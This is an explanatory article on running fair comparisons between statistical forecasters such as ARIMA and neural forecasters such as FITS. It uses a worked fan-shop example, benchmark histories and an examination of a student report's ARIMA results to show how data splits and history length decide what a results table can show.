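# Fair comparison of statistical and neural forecasters

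## Statistical and neural forecasters, and how they are compared

Time series forecasting predicts later values of a quantity from its past values, such as next week's electricity load from years of hourly readings. Two families of methods dominate the published comparisons. Statistical models, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, describe a series with a short equation and a few estimated coefficients. Neural networks have thousands or millions of coefficients, usually estimated from many series at once. Papers comparing the two have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes on the same data, and much of the disagreement comes from how the comparisons were run.

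### One forecast, worked by hand

A series is a sequence of observations over time, such as a shop's quarterly sales of cooling fans. Suppose the shop sells 10, 20, 40 and 14 fans in its first year and 12, 24, 44 and 16 in its second, and then wants a forecast for the third. The end of the second year is the forecast origin, the last time step whose value a method may use. The eight known quarters form the training period, and the four quarters ahead are the horizon. To judge a method, an evaluator holds back the values after the origin (the test period) and compares the forecasts with them. Suppose the shop sells 14, 29, 46 and 20 fans in the third year.

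Two reference forecasts need no fitting. The last-value, or naive, forecast repeats the latest observation, 16, for all four quarters. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, which gives 12, 24, 44 and 16. Sales in the second year exceeded those of the same quarter a year before by 2, 4, 4 and 2 fans, an average of 3, so a slightly better method than either adds 3 to each of the second-year figures.

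| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | MSE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 14 | 29 | 46 | 20 | | |
| Last value | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 272.25 | 4.08 |
| Seasonal naive | 12 | 24 | 44 | 16 | 12.25 | 1.08 |
| Last year plus 3 | 15 | 27 | 47 | 19 | 1.75 | 0.42 |

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared misses. The seasonal naive forecast misses by 2, 5, 2 and 4, the squares are 4, 25, 4 and 16, and their mean is 12.25. The trouble with MSE is that it depends on the units: a shop ten times the size would have an MSE a hundred times as large for forecasts of the same quality. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, to get round this. With n training observations, a season of m steps and a horizon of k steps, it is

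MASE = [ (1/k) · Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| ] ÷ [ (1/(n − m)) · Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| ]

where y is the actual value and ŷ the forecast. The upper sum runs over the k test steps and the lower one over the training steps from m + 1 to n. The divisor is therefore the average miss of the seasonal naive forecast on past data, which for the shop is 3 fans. The seasonal naive row still scores 1.08 and not 1, because sales grew a little faster in the third year than in the second. The two measures also reward different forecasts. A squared error favours a forecast of the mean and an absolute error a forecast of the median, so on lopsided data the winner can change with the measure.

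Four errors from a single origin are weak evidence. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) recommend rolling the origin forward when the series is long enough, which gives many test windows, each made of one origin and the held-out values after it. At each new origin, the evaluator can re-estimate a model or only feed it the new values, and that choice can bias the comparison. The paper also shows why every results table should include the reference forecasts. On a random walk, where each change from the last value is pure chance, the last-value forecast is the best possible in theory. In the paper's simulated example, it had a root mean squared error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest.

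### ARIMA and the network

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. A non-seasonal model has three orders, p, d and q. The order d counts how many times the modeller differences the series, that is, replaces each value with its change from the step before, which takes out a trend. The model then predicts the differenced value from its own last p values and from the last q forecast errors. Written out, ARIMA(2,1,1) is

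wₜ = c + φ₁wₜ₋₁ + φ₂wₜ₋₂ + θ₁εₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with wₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

where the φs, θ₁ and c are the estimated coefficients and εₜ is the part of the new value that the model could not foresee. Seasonal orders P, D and Q do the same work at a distance of whole seasons, so a monthly model can use last August to predict this August. The general form is compact if B stands for "one step back", so that Byₜ = yₜ₋₁:

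φ(B) Φ(Bᵐ) (1 − B)ᵈ (1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ yₜ = c + θ(B) Θ(Bᵐ) εₜ

φ(B) is shorthand for 1 − φ₁B − φ₂B² and so on up to p terms, and the other three Greek letters abbreviate similar sums. The better method for the fan shop is a model of this kind, ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)₄ with c = 3, or yₜ = yₜ₋₄ + 3 + εₜ. *Seasonal Models*, a set of Penn State course notes, gives a more typical case, an ARIMA(1,0,0)(0,1,1)₁₂ fitted to 600 months of flow in the Colorado River. In this model, each month's change from a year earlier is 0.51 times the previous month's change from a year earlier, minus 0.88 times the surprise of twelve months ago, plus a new surprise. The fitted constant is close to zero, so it adds little to the forecast.

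Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, automated the choice of ARIMA orders. Their software uses statistical tests to decide on differencing, fits a few candidate models, and then moves step by step to neighbouring orders until a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients stops improving. Programs of this type are called AutoARIMA. The same package also automates exponential smoothing (ETS), which carries a running level forward, ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁, and adds trend and seasonal parts where they suit the data.

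A neural forecaster starts from a lookback window, the most recent L values, and turns it into the H values of the horizon. In the simplest version each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = bₕ + wₕ,₁yₜ + wₕ,₂yₜ₋₁ + … (L terms, with separate weights for every step h)

Larger networks add more layers between input and output, with a non-linear function after each. During training, the window slides along the training period, and each position gives one example, consisting of an input stretch and the values that followed it. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error over all the examples. Training needs many examples. With a lookback of four quarters and a horizon of four, the shop's eight quarters give only one example for 20 coefficients. An hourly series with a lookback and horizon of 96 steps needs 9,312 coefficients even in the simplest network, but a few years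 of readings give tens of thousands of overlapping examples. Networks of this sort predict the whole horizon directly, whereas an ARIMA model normally predicts one step and uses that prediction to compute the next.

### Local, global and pretrained models

The number of series used to estimate a model often matters more than the model's family. A local model's parameters are estimated from a single series, while a global model's are estimated jointly from many. ARIMA and ETS models are nearly always local. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* that a neural network can be either. They regard the division into "statistical" and "machine learning" methods as largely tribal and find the local–global distinction more useful. A global model can still forecast each series from that series' own past alone, using weights estimated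 from all the series.

The distinction explains a lot of early disappointment with neural networks. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) trained a separate small network on each monthly series, using up to five past values as input. With five inputs, the network had eleven hidden nodes and 78 coefficients, for a series of roughly a hundred observations. A global network with a million weights can be less likely to overfit, provided that it is trained on enough related series.

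A pretrained model, or foundation model, extends pooling to series from many fields. Its developer trains it once on a large collection of these series, and the user applies it to a new series with no further training. Examples include Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai.

### Two questions under one name

Asking whether neural networks forecast better than ARIMA can mean two things. An in-use comparison tests which would serve a user better when each is run competently, with the network tuned and trained on every related series available, and the ARIMA model given the right seasonality. A same-data comparison tests which kind of model learns more from the same data, so the evaluator must remove any advantage that comes from extra series. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a protocol that is fair for one can be badly unfair for the other.

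A 2018 study by Makridakis and his co-authors took 1,045 monthly series, held back the last 18 months of each, and fitted ten machine-learning models and eight statistical methods to one series at a time. This was fair as a same-data comparison, because every method had the same data to learn from. As an in-use comparison it put the networks at a disadvantage, since a competent user with 1,045 series would be unlikely to train a separate network for each one.

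In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tested four network designs on the same series, training each network on all the series together. They scored the forecasts with sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, where lower is better. The best of the 2018 networks had scored 12.09. The median forecast of 200 global networks scored 10.41, ahead of ETS at 11.17 and the median of ETS and ARIMA at 10.97. This design is much fairer for the in-use question, though a user would also consider that the networks took about 20,700 minutes of computing, against 78 for the statistical pair, plus some 7,300 hours of tuning. For the same-data question it is unfair in the opposite direction, because each ETS model learned from one series and each network from 1,045.

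These scores don't isolate the effect of pooling either, because the networks also had new designs, a long search for good settings and the benefit of averaging. None of the four designs beat ETS on average MASE on its own (0.91 to 0.97, against 0.90). Pooling doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Makridakis and his colleagues trained a plain linear regression across all 3,003 series of the M3 collection, and it scored 16.99, worse than the 15.46 of Naive 2, a last-value forecast with a seasonal adjustment. *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (2026) is designed to distinguish such effects by fixing the protocol, building a strong statistical baseline, and then crediting gains to information, architecture and combination separately.

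Training methods on the same data does not by itself make a comparison fair either. *SynForecast* (2026) compares methods on artificial series at set history lengths, and statistical methods had the lowest error in nine of ten rows. But the form of ETS was selected from the data, while the networks were untuned and trained for a fixed number of steps. On hourly series with the full history, raising that number from 300 to 1,000 brought one network, NHITS, nearly level with the seasonal naive forecast (MASE 1.192 against 1.188). *SynForecast* cautions that its margins do not isolate the effect of method class.

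### From the M competitions to pretrained models

Open competitions supplied most of the early evidence. M3, published in 2000, covered 3,003 series, and the statistical Theta method was the most accurate, with an average sMAPE of 13.0. An automated neural network scored 14.1, in the middle of the field, and Naive 2 scored 15.5. In March 2018, Makridakis and colleagues published a study of 1,045 of those series, in which even the best machine-learning model was less accurate at forecasting one step ahead than every statistical method except Naive 2. *The M4 Competition* (2018), published that October, similarly reported that none of its six pure machine-learning entries beat the benchmark, a combination of forecasts, and that only one beat Naive 2. The winner of M4, however, was Slawek Smyl's hybrid of statistical and machine-learning parts, which learned across series.

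From 2021, machine learning researchers turned to long horizons, often hundreds of steps, and to transformers, the network design behind modern language models. Informer won an outstanding paper award at the AAAI conference that year. On one hourly series of electrical transformer temperatures, forecast 720 steps ahead, it had an MSE of 0.269 against 0.659 for ARIMA. Hewamalage and colleagues reran the test in 2022 with an ARIMA model that included the daily and yearly cycles, and its MSE was 0.140. They also found that Autoformer, another 2021 model, did worse than the last-value forecast on exchange rates at every horizon they checked. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2022 that a single linear layer, trained directly for each horizon, outperformed all the transformers they considered. Pretrained models followed from late 2023. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam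 and Mohammed, 2026) compared six-month-ahead forecasts of monthly sales to 1,887 customers of one American firm. TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, with no training on the firm's data, had MASEs of 0.926 and 0.929. The global networks N-HiTS and DeepAR, which were trained on the data, scored 0.929 and 0.932, and an automatically selected ETS model scored 1.035. Many of these customers' series are short and spiky, which leaves a local model such as ETS little to estimate from.

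## A published table examined: ARIMA against FITS

*Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (Eefsen, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) is a report on a small neural forecaster named FITS, posted in June 2024 by four students at the Technical University of Denmark. The students rebuilt the network, reran its published experiments and added an ARIMA column to their main results table. The work began as a university project, so it should not be held to the standard of a major benchmark. It is a good worked example because the students state how few ARIMA runs they made, which scores they copied from other papers, and why they left most of the ARIMA column blank, so a reader can check the comparison step by step.

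### How FITS makes a forecast

FITS works on frequencies instead of the values themselves. It first rescales the lookback window to mean zero and unit variance. A Fourier transform then rewrites the window as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (its position in the cycle). A filter drops the fastest waves, which the designers treat as noise. A single linear layer converts the remaining waves into those of a longer series that covers both the lookback window and the horizon. Finally, FITS turns these waves back into values and undoes the rescaling.

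On the hourly ETTh1 data, for example, the lookback is 360 hours, so with a horizon of 96 the output covers 456 hours. A daily cycle repeats 15 times in the input and 19 times in the output, so the layer has to learn to carry the strength of wave 15 over to wave 19, with the right phase. This takes only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters, while the transformers of 2021 and 2022 have millions. The design suggests that FITS should struggle with exchange rates, which have no regular cycle to carry over, and with cycles too long to fit in the output.

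### How the students built the table

The table covers nine datasets used in most papers on long-horizon forecasting. Weather has 21 meteorological measurements from Germany, Traffic has readings from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, and Electricity has the consumption of 321 customers. ILI has weekly data on influenza-like illness in the United States. Four ETT datasets track the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers, hourly (ETTh1, ETTh2) or every 15 minutes (ETTm1, ETTm2). Exchange has the daily exchange rates of eight countries. The students forecast each dataset at four horizons (96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks for ILI), which gives 36 cells per model. They kept the last fifth of each dataset for testing and averaged the MSE over all its series.

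The FITS scores in the table come from the paper's own runs, but most of the other columns are copied. The scores for two linear models, DLinear and NLinear, and for the last-value forecast come from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, which compared single linear layers with transformers. DLinear splits the window into a smoothed trend and a remainder and gives each its own layer. NLinear subtracts the last value before its layer and adds it back afterwards. The scores for PatchTST, a transformer that reads the window in short segments, come from the paper that introduced it. The footnote under the table gives the correct sources, since the copied numbers match the originals almost everywhere, but a passage on the data credits them to a different 2023 paper. One exception is on ETTm2, where the mean absolute errors for the larger PatchTST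 repeat DLinear's by mistake, though the mean squared errors are unaffected.

Copying scores is normal practice, and retraining every model would have taken the students far too long. They did check the FITS column, where their MSEs came within about 0.01 of the published ones. They also reran DLinear on Exchange elsewhere in the report, and the result gives reason to be wary of copied scores. At 720 days, the copied MSE is 0.643, the best in its row, but their run scored 1.040, worse than both FITS and the last-value forecast. That run used the 336-day lookback that Zeng and colleagues give as their default.

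The students ran AutoARIMA on 100 samples per dataset, and only at the shortest horizon. These runs fill 8 of the 36 cells. Electricity has no ARIMA score.

### The eight scores

The table below gives the MSE at the shortest horizon, with the time that horizon covers.

| Dataset | Forecast covers | ARIMA | Last value | DLinear | FITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 16 hours | 0.239 | 0.259 | 0.176 | 0.143 |
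| Traffic | 4 days | 1.448 | 2.723 | 0.410 | 0.386 |
| Electricity | 4 days | blank | 1.588 | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| ILI | 24 weeks | 9.249 | 6.587 | 2.215 | 2.497 |
| ETTh1 | 4 days | 0.839 | 1.295 | 0.375 | 0.373 |
| ETTh2 | 4 days | 0.444 | 0.432 | 0.289 | 0.270 |
| ETTm1 | 1 day | 0.910 | 1.214 | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| ETTm2 | 1 day | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.167 | 0.162 |
| Exchange | 96 days | 0.074 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

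ARIMA beats the last-value forecast on six of the eight datasets. It beats FITS on one, Exchange, where it has the lowest MSE of any model with a score. The students' column of relative improvements, which compares FITS with its best rival, puts FITS 14.94% behind ARIMA there. The ARIMA cells are blank at 192, 336 and 720 days.

On Exchange, ARIMA beats the last-value forecast by only 0.007, and that lead may depend on which test windows were used. The last fifth of the data covers about 1,517 days, which gives roughly 1,420 overlapping test windows of 96 days. If a "sample" means one window, ARIMA was scored on 100 of them, while the other methods were scored on the full test period. The students don't state how they chose the 100. If they took consecutive windows, ARIMA's whole score comes from 195 days, or about two separate 96-day stretches, and a calm half-year in the currency markets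 could produce a lead that small. Scoring the last-value forecast on the same 100 windows would have shown whether ARIMA still had a lead.

*Preformer* (2022) offers some outside support for a strong ARIMA on this dataset. In a test on single series, ARIMA had the lowest error on Exchange at 96 days, ahead of several transformers. It is fairly safe to conclude that ARIMA is competitive with neural models on exchange rates at this horizon. It is much less clear whether ARIMA improves on repeating yesterday's rate.

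On ETTh1, ARIMA has more than twice the error of FITS, 0.839 against 0.373. It does beat the last-value forecast, but that forecast repeats a single hour's value for four days, which makes it a weak baseline for data with a strong daily cycle. A seasonal naive forecast would be a better reference, but the table doesn't include one. The students' appendix describes ARIMA using only the orders p, d and q, without the seasonal orders. If their AutoARIMA runs were limited in the same way, they could not directly represent the cycle that FITS is built to exploit. This would fit the pattern of the scores rather well, since ARIMA does worst against FITS on datasets with a clear daily or yearly cycle, and best on Exchange, which has none.

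The ILI row is the oddest. The last-value forecast is itself an ARIMA model, ARIMA(0,1,0) with no constant, so AutoARIMA could have chosen it for every window. It evidently chose something else, and its MSE was 40% higher. Flu cases climb steeply in winter and then collapse, so a model without a yearly cycle, fitted to a short stretch of the climb, may extend it for another 24 weeks. This is a guess, and it can't be tested from this table, which has only one version of ARIMA. The small sample is less of a worry here, because ILI has only about 170 test windows in total.

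### Weak at long horizons?

Eefsen and colleagues offer three explanations for ARIMA's poor results and its blank cells. One is that ARIMA does badly at long horizons because its uncertainty grows with each step. Early errors do carry over to later steps, because ARIMA normally makes iterated forecasts, each built on the one before. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts tend to have smaller variance than direct ones but accumulate errors, so they work better with short horizons and accurate one-step models.

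The table cannot show this weakness, however, because it reports ARIMA at only one horizon per dataset. That horizon is 96 steps for seven of the eight datasets, and across those seven, ARIMA's error ranges from 0.85 times that of FITS on Exchange to 3.75 times on Traffic. The horizon therefore can't explain the differences between them.

Other methods' errors also grow with the horizon. On Exchange, from 96 to 720 days, the MSE of FITS rises from 0.087 to 0.951 and that of the last-value forecast from 0.081 to 0.823. The last-value forecast has a lower MSE than FITS at all four horizons. It is a special case of ARIMA, so the blank Exchange cells are among those where ARIMA had the best chance of beating FITS again.

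Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Preformer*, the proposed network overtook ARIMA on Exchange at the longer horizons, which favours the students' explanation. But that network's MSE at 336 days was 0.426, and Eefsen and colleagues reported 0.370 for the last-value forecast on a single Exchange series at the same horizon. If both papers used the same series and test period, which seems likely, even a trivial ARIMA model would have beaten the network. In the students' own appendix, ARIMA follows an artificial noisy wave almost perfectly, but on an artificial series of three combined waves with an upward drift it wins only at short horizons and loses to the last-value forecast at longer ones. In the 2022 rerun by Hewamalage and colleagues, ARIMA beat Informer at 720 steps. ARIMA may well do worse at longer horizons on some data, but that is a poor general reason for leaving the cells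 empty.

### Too slow to run?

The students also write that ARIMA took an abnormally long time compared with FITS, especially on datasets with many series. They give no timings, but the claim is plausible. If each sample meant fitting a model to every series in a dataset, the eight filled cells needed about 92,600 fits, 86,200 of them for Traffic. Running time therefore explains the limit of 100 samples quite well.

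Computing time doesn't explain which cells are blank. Traffic has 862 series and an ARIMA score, while Electricity has only 321 series and no score, and the students give no reason for the gap. ILI has seven series of 966 weeks each, small enough for a laptop, but still lacks scores at 36, 48 and 60 weeks. More importantly, a longer ARIMA forecast takes almost no extra computing time. Nearly all the time goes into choosing the orders and estimating the coefficients. After that, producing 720 steps instead of 96 means running the same equation a few hundred more times. The students could have filled most of the column from models they had already fitted, with slightly fewer usable windows at the longest horizons.

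### Too little data?

The most serious of the three explanations is a short remark about the data used to fit ARIMA. Eefsen and colleagues say they fitted it only on the observed part of the test data, whereas FITS had a training set. The same sentence describes ARIMA as "trained on the forecasting part". Taken literally, this would mean that ARIMA was fitted to the values it had to predict, which is hard to reconcile with an MSE of 9.249 on ILI. More likely they meant that they scored it on that part. Each AutoARIMA run was probably fitted to one lookback window and nothing before it.

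That would be a large handicap on ETTh1. The training period has about 10,450 hours for each of seven series, and FITS learned from all of them. If the students gave ARIMA the same lookback as FITS, it had only 360 hours (15 days) of one series from which to choose its orders and estimate its coefficients. A window that short can't contain a yearly cycle, and it gives little evidence of how weekends differ from weekdays.

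The table can't show how much this mattered, because that would require results for ARIMA fitted both to the window and to the full history up to the same origin. The remark still changes how to read the whole column. A same-data comparison would have given ARIMA the series' training period. An in-use comparison would also have modelled the daily season, as any competent user would. The table instead compares a network trained on years of data with a statistical model fitted afresh to each window, so the gap between them combines the effects of model choice and amount of history.

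The gaps on Traffic (a factor of 3.75) and ETTm1 (nearly 3) would probably remain with a fairer sample of windows, and perhaps with a longer history too if the model still had no daily cycle. But the table shows only that this AutoARIMA setup did much worse than FITS at the shortest horizon on data with strong cycles. Concluding that ARIMA is worse than FITS in general requires assuming that the setup made no difference and guessing the values of 28 blank cells.

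The students' main conclusion doesn't depend on the ARIMA column. They find that FITS does well on periodic data and badly on data without cycles, and the comparison with DLinear and the last-value forecast is enough to show this. They deserve credit for testing it, because the original FITS paper didn't include ILI and Exchange, two of the datasets where FITS does worst. They also tested two American stocks, General Dynamics and Marathon Oil, but unfortunately dropped ARIMA there. When they forecast a single price or exchange-rate series from its own past, repeating the last value was the best method in 26 of 48 comparisons. ARIMA's only win had come under the same conditions.

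### Leaving ARIMA out altogether

Most of the papers the students copied from had no ARIMA column. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), for example, introduced PatchTST with a table of eight datasets, four horizons and eight models. None of the eight models is statistical, and the table doesn't include a last-value or seasonal naive forecast.

The paper reran three older transformers, FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer, at six lookbacks and kept the best score for each dataset and horizon, out of concern that the usual lookback of 96 steps would make them look worse than they were. If anything, this favors the older networks. The reruns changed some results considerably. Informer's MSE on ETTh2 at 96 steps is 1.549 in the paper's table, against 3.755 in the one by Zeng and colleagues, and Autoformer's on ETTm2 is 0.205 against 0.255.

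Nie and colleagues gave traditional models none of this treatment. In an appendix, they group ARIMA with several older neural networks and write that earlier work had shown these models to be less effective than transformers at long horizons, citing the Informer paper by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) and *Autoformer* (2021).

ARIMA's loss to Informer, which PatchTST beats, is a weak reason to leave ARIMA out of the table. ARIMA's scores in the earlier papers depended on how it was set up, and the 2022 rerun did not reproduce its loss in the Informer paper. Zeng and colleagues also pointed out that all the non-transformer baselines in those papers made iterated forecasts, while the transformers mostly forecast the whole horizon directly. They suspected that much of the transformers' advantage came from this difference, and the success of their direct linear layers supports them. By late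 2022, a loss to Informer was therefore weak evidence against any method. On Exchange at 96 days, Informer's MSE was 0.847, about ten times that of the last-value forecast.

The PatchTST paper also omits Exchange, on the grounds that in an efficient market the best forecast of tomorrow's price is today's, and that Zeng and colleagues had already found that repeating the last value matches or beats the best models on this dataset. That is a reasonable argument against ranking sophisticated models on exchange rates. But the paper had already left out most of the simple forecasts, and omitting Exchange also removes the dataset on which the simplest forecasts do best. The omission also explains why PatchTST has no scores in the Exchange rows of the students' table.

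These gaps have mostly closed. Benchmarks published since 2025, including *SynForecast* and the customer-sales comparison by Islam and Mohammed, generally score statistical models alongside neural ones, so readers can see direct results where older papers gave a citation.

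## Decide what data each forecaster may see

An ARIMA column in a results table is hard to interpret without knowing what data the model received. The same AutoARIMA program can be fitted to a year of readings or to two weeks, and it may or may not receive the readings that arrive after training ends. The standard benchmark code fixes these choices for neural networks, but each evaluator has to make them for statistical models.

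### The timeline

Long-horizon benchmarks split each dataset chronologically into training, validation and test periods. The evaluator fits the network's weights on the training period, uses the validation period to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and uses the test period only for scoring.

ETTh1 is usually described as 17,420 hours of data on seven channels (six load measurements and the oil temperature of one transformer), split into 12, 4 and 4 months, as in *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026). Sixty per cent of those hours would give 10,452 training hours per channel, or about 73,000 values over all seven. But Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSFLab*, a toolkit for forecasting research, that the standard code uses only the first 14,400 rows. It treats a month as 30 days, so training gets 8,640 hours, validation and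 test get 2,880 each, and the last 3,020 hours are dropped. A network trained on all seven channels therefore learns from 60,480 values. The same would hold for FITS if the Danish students used the usual loader.

Copies of the code also differ. Hugging Face's *Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) dataset*, a loading script for the same files, has the same 8,640 training hours, but as written, its test windows begin where training ends, so they cover both the validation and test months. At the default horizon of 24 hours, the first 120 of its 240 test windows are also the validation windows. An evaluator who tuned a network on that validation set would score it partly on the tuning data. Shen and colleagues trace another error to the original Informer code, which drops the last incomplete batch of test windows. Many later studies copied this error, so an ARIMA model scored on every window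 would be tested on slightly different data from the models in those studies.

With a lookback of 360 hours and a horizon of 96, the training period yields 8,185 overlapping examples per channel. In the test period, the usual rule, as in *MixBench-TS* (2026), is that a window's lookback may come from the preceding period but its targets must lie inside its own period. The earliest test forecast therefore uses hours 11,161 to 11,520 to predict the next 96. The last origin is hour 14,304, which makes 2,785 origins. The table places a network and four ways of running ARIMA on this timeline.

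| | Training, hours 1–8,640 | Validation, hours 8,641–11,520 | Test hours before the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with frozen weights | estimates weights | guides settings and stopping | reads the last 360 hours |
| ARIMA, single forecast | estimates coefficients | unused | unused |
| ARIMA, fit once and update | estimates coefficients | reads all | reads all |
| ARIMA, refit on the full past | estimates coefficients | estimates coefficients | estimates coefficients |
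| ARIMA, refit on the window | unused | unused | estimates coefficients from the last 360 hours |

For the earliest test windows, part of the 360-hour input falls in the validation period. Some networks also use the other six channels at the forecast origin, for a total of 2,520 input values, while an ordinary ARIMA model uses only its own channel.

### Four ways to run ARIMA

We can illustrate the four ways with the fan shop. Its model was yₜ = yₜ₋₄ + c + εₜ, with c = 3 estimated from the first two years. The third year has now passed, with sales of 14, 29, 46 and 20, and the shop wants a forecast for the fourth.

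| | c | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast from the end of year 2 | 3 | 18 | 30 | 50 | 22 |
| Fit once and update with year 3 | 3 | 17 | 32 | 49 | 23 |
| Refit on years 1 to 3 | 3.125 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 23.1 |
| Refit on the last four quarters | none | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Adding the new year's data changes each forecast by one or two fans, while re-estimating c changes it by an eighth of a fan. With only four quarters, the program has no pair of matching quarters from which to estimate c, so it must use something simpler, here the last value. The shop's numbers are invented, but the same distinctions apply to ETTh1.

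**Single forecast.** The evaluator fits ARIMA on the training period and forecasts all later values from the end of that period. On ETTh1, ARIMA then predicts the test hours from 2,881 to 5,760 steps ahead, while the network predicts the same hours from 1 to 96 steps ahead. Both results would appear under "horizon 96" in a results table.

Figures from Shen and colleagues show how bad this can get. The oil temperature averages 17.13 in the training period, with a standard deviation of 9.18, and 4.85 in the test period, with a standard deviation of 3.15. So far past the end of its data, a stationary ARIMA model forecasts its estimated mean, roughly 17. Benchmarks on this dataset measure errors in training standard deviations, so the MSE on this channel would be about (12.28/9.18)² + (3.15/9.18)², or 1.9. A constant forecast at the test period's own mean would score 0.12. An ARIMA model that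 differences the series would forecast the last level it received, which could be better or worse depending on the season in which training ended.

In this setup, ARIMA makes its forecast once and never updates it with new data. This is fair when every method forecasts from the same single origin, as in the 2018 study by Makridakis and his co-authors, but badly unfair to ARIMA when the network it is compared with gets fresh input for each window.

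**Fit once and update.** The coefficients stay fixed, but the model receives every new observation up to the forecast origin. Nixtla's *Incremental forecasting*, documentation for a widely used Python library, describes the same operation for machine-learning models, in which the software appends new values and recalculates the inputs without changing the learned parameters. This approach is the closest match to a frozen network, and it resembles a service that re-estimates its models once a year and issues forecasts every day.

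The match isn't perfect. ARIMA learned from one channel and the network from seven. ARIMA's error terms can give it some information from before the 360-hour window, but a fixed coefficient can also preserve an outdated level. A stationary model whose forecast closes 5% of the remaining gap to its mean each hour will have closed 71% of the original gap after 24 hours and more than 99% after 96. If its mean for the oil temperature is still the training mean of 17, its four-day forecasts will drift towards 17 even when the latest value is 5. FITS avoids this problem by rescaling each window. Differencing does a similar job for ARIMA, so the evaluator should check that the chosen orders include it.

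When the program **refits on the full past**, it re-estimates the model at each origin from every observation so far. Statisticians call this an expanding window, and a careful analyst with one important series would do the same. At the last ETTh1 origin, the program fits ARIMA to 14,304 hours of its channel, 66% more than the training period alone.

Refitting ARIMA at each origin lets it learn from test data without a leak, because it uses only data from before the origin. But it favours ARIMA over a network with frozen weights whenever the series behaves differently after training, as the oil temperature does. An evaluator can remove this advantage by retraining the network too, or measure it by also scoring an ARIMA fitted only once. The computation is an obstacle, since at a horizon of 96, refitting ARIMA at every origin takes 2,785 fits for each of the seven channels, or 19,495 in total.

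**Refitting on the window** means fitting a new ARIMA model to each lookback window and ignoring the rest of the history. The network then learns from 60,480 values and each ARIMA model from 360, a ratio of 168 to 1. Eefsen and colleagues probably ran ARIMA this way for their FITS table.

Fitting a statistical model only on the context window given to a neural model provides both with the same input, but not the same information. Training has already determined the function that the neural model applies to the window, while ARIMA must also estimate its function from the window. *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025) uses this design to compare pretrained models with AutoARIMA and seasonal ARIMA, and notes that it departs from the convention of calibrating statistical models on the available data.

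The design matches a real situation, a newly installed meter with two weeks of readings. A firm with such a meter has only those two weeks to fit ARIMA on, and it may well prefer a model trained elsewhere. If the comparison is meant to test that use, the write-up should state this, because the results don't carry over to meters with years of data.

### What a short history costs

In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) measured how much a short history reduces forecast accuracy. They forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition four times, giving each method the last 24, 48 or 96 observations or the full history (median length 281 months). Their pretrained models included TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter network that Google released in August 2026, and the much smaller TiRex. Their classical combination is a plain average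 of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA. The table gives the mean MASE.

| Months given | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | Classical combination | TimesFM-3 | TiRex | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.175 | 1.129 | 1.096 | 1.046 | 1.027 | 1.306 |
| 48 | 1.019 | 0.996 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 1.306 |
| 96 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.949 | 1.306 |
| Full history | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.916 | 1.306 |

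AutoARIMA's error is 12% higher than TimesFM-3's with 24 observations, but the difference is only 1% with the full history. The longer history cuts AutoARIMA's error by 20%. A paper could therefore report either a clear win for the pretrained model or a near tie, with the same series, test period and software, by changing only the number of months it gives ARIMA.

Ebrahim and colleagues calculated the MASE divisor from the full history in every row, so the rows are comparable and differ only in the information given to the methods. If they had calculated it from the truncated history, the divisor would have changed too, and with 24 months it would have rested on only 12 year-on-year differences. With the divisor fixed, the seasonal naive column stays constant, as it should.

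About 60% of the gap at 24 observations disappears if the statistical entry is the classical combination, and at 48 the combination is slightly ahead of TimesFM-3. Ebrahim and colleagues added this experiment to their original plan and didn't test the differences at 24 for significance. Separately, they couldn't rule out that some pretrained models had already seen M4 series.

Their simulations suggest that two years of monthly data hurt so much because the history is too short to estimate even the right model. The artificial series came from a seasonal ARIMA process, and the true model was among AutoARIMA's candidates. With 24 observations, AutoARIMA still chose a seasonal form for none of the 200 series, and its MASE was 2.284 against 1.321 for TimesFM-3. From 48 observations on, it found the seasonal structure and its error was 21–24% below that of TimesFM-3. The seasonal naive forecast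 was more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length, because it uses the known period and estimates nothing.

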